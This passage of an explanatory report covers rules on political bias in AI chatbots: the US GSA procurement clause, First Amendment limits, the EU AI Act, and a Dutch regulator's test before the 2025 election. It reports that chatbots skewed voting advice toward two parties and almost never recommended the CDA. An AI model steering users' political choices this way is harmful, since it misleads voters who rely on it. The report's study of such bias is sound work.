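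OMB's memo leaves out the example of DEI when it restates the principle. But GSA's March draft named DEI again, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes. GSA's final clause allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. A future administration could use the same wording against a model that volunteered conservative views.

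The government's defenders can fairly answer the charge of censorship by saying that any buyer may decide what to buy, and that companies remain free to sell other models to the public. Fisher and colleagues warn that rules on what companies may publish could violate the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as individuals', but conditions on a purchase are less restrictive. Such conditions could still affect ordinary users if a company finds it cheaper to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government.

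Publishing the test questions and pass marks would reduce the risk of a partisan test, and so would having both parties choose the evaluators. Some risk would remain because someone still has to decide which topics are true counterparts.

### European rules and warnings

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It also classifies as high-risk systems that are intended to influence how people vote. A general-purpose chatbot with an unintended slant would rarely fit either description, even if voters use it to choose a party.

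Regulators have so far relied partly on warnings. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two established voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* adds that the chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when the user's views matched the party's exactly.

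A left-right score could miss this failure. If a chatbot recommends a far-right party to half of its users and a left-wing party to the other half, its average recommendation may sit near the centre, even though CDA supporters always get the wrong advice.

The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that chatbots "consistently fail" as voting aids, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). The authority advised voters not to use them this way, but its warning didn't require companies to change anything. Voting guides such as StemWijzer have biases too, since someone chooses their questions, but they use the same questions and the same published party positions for every voter.
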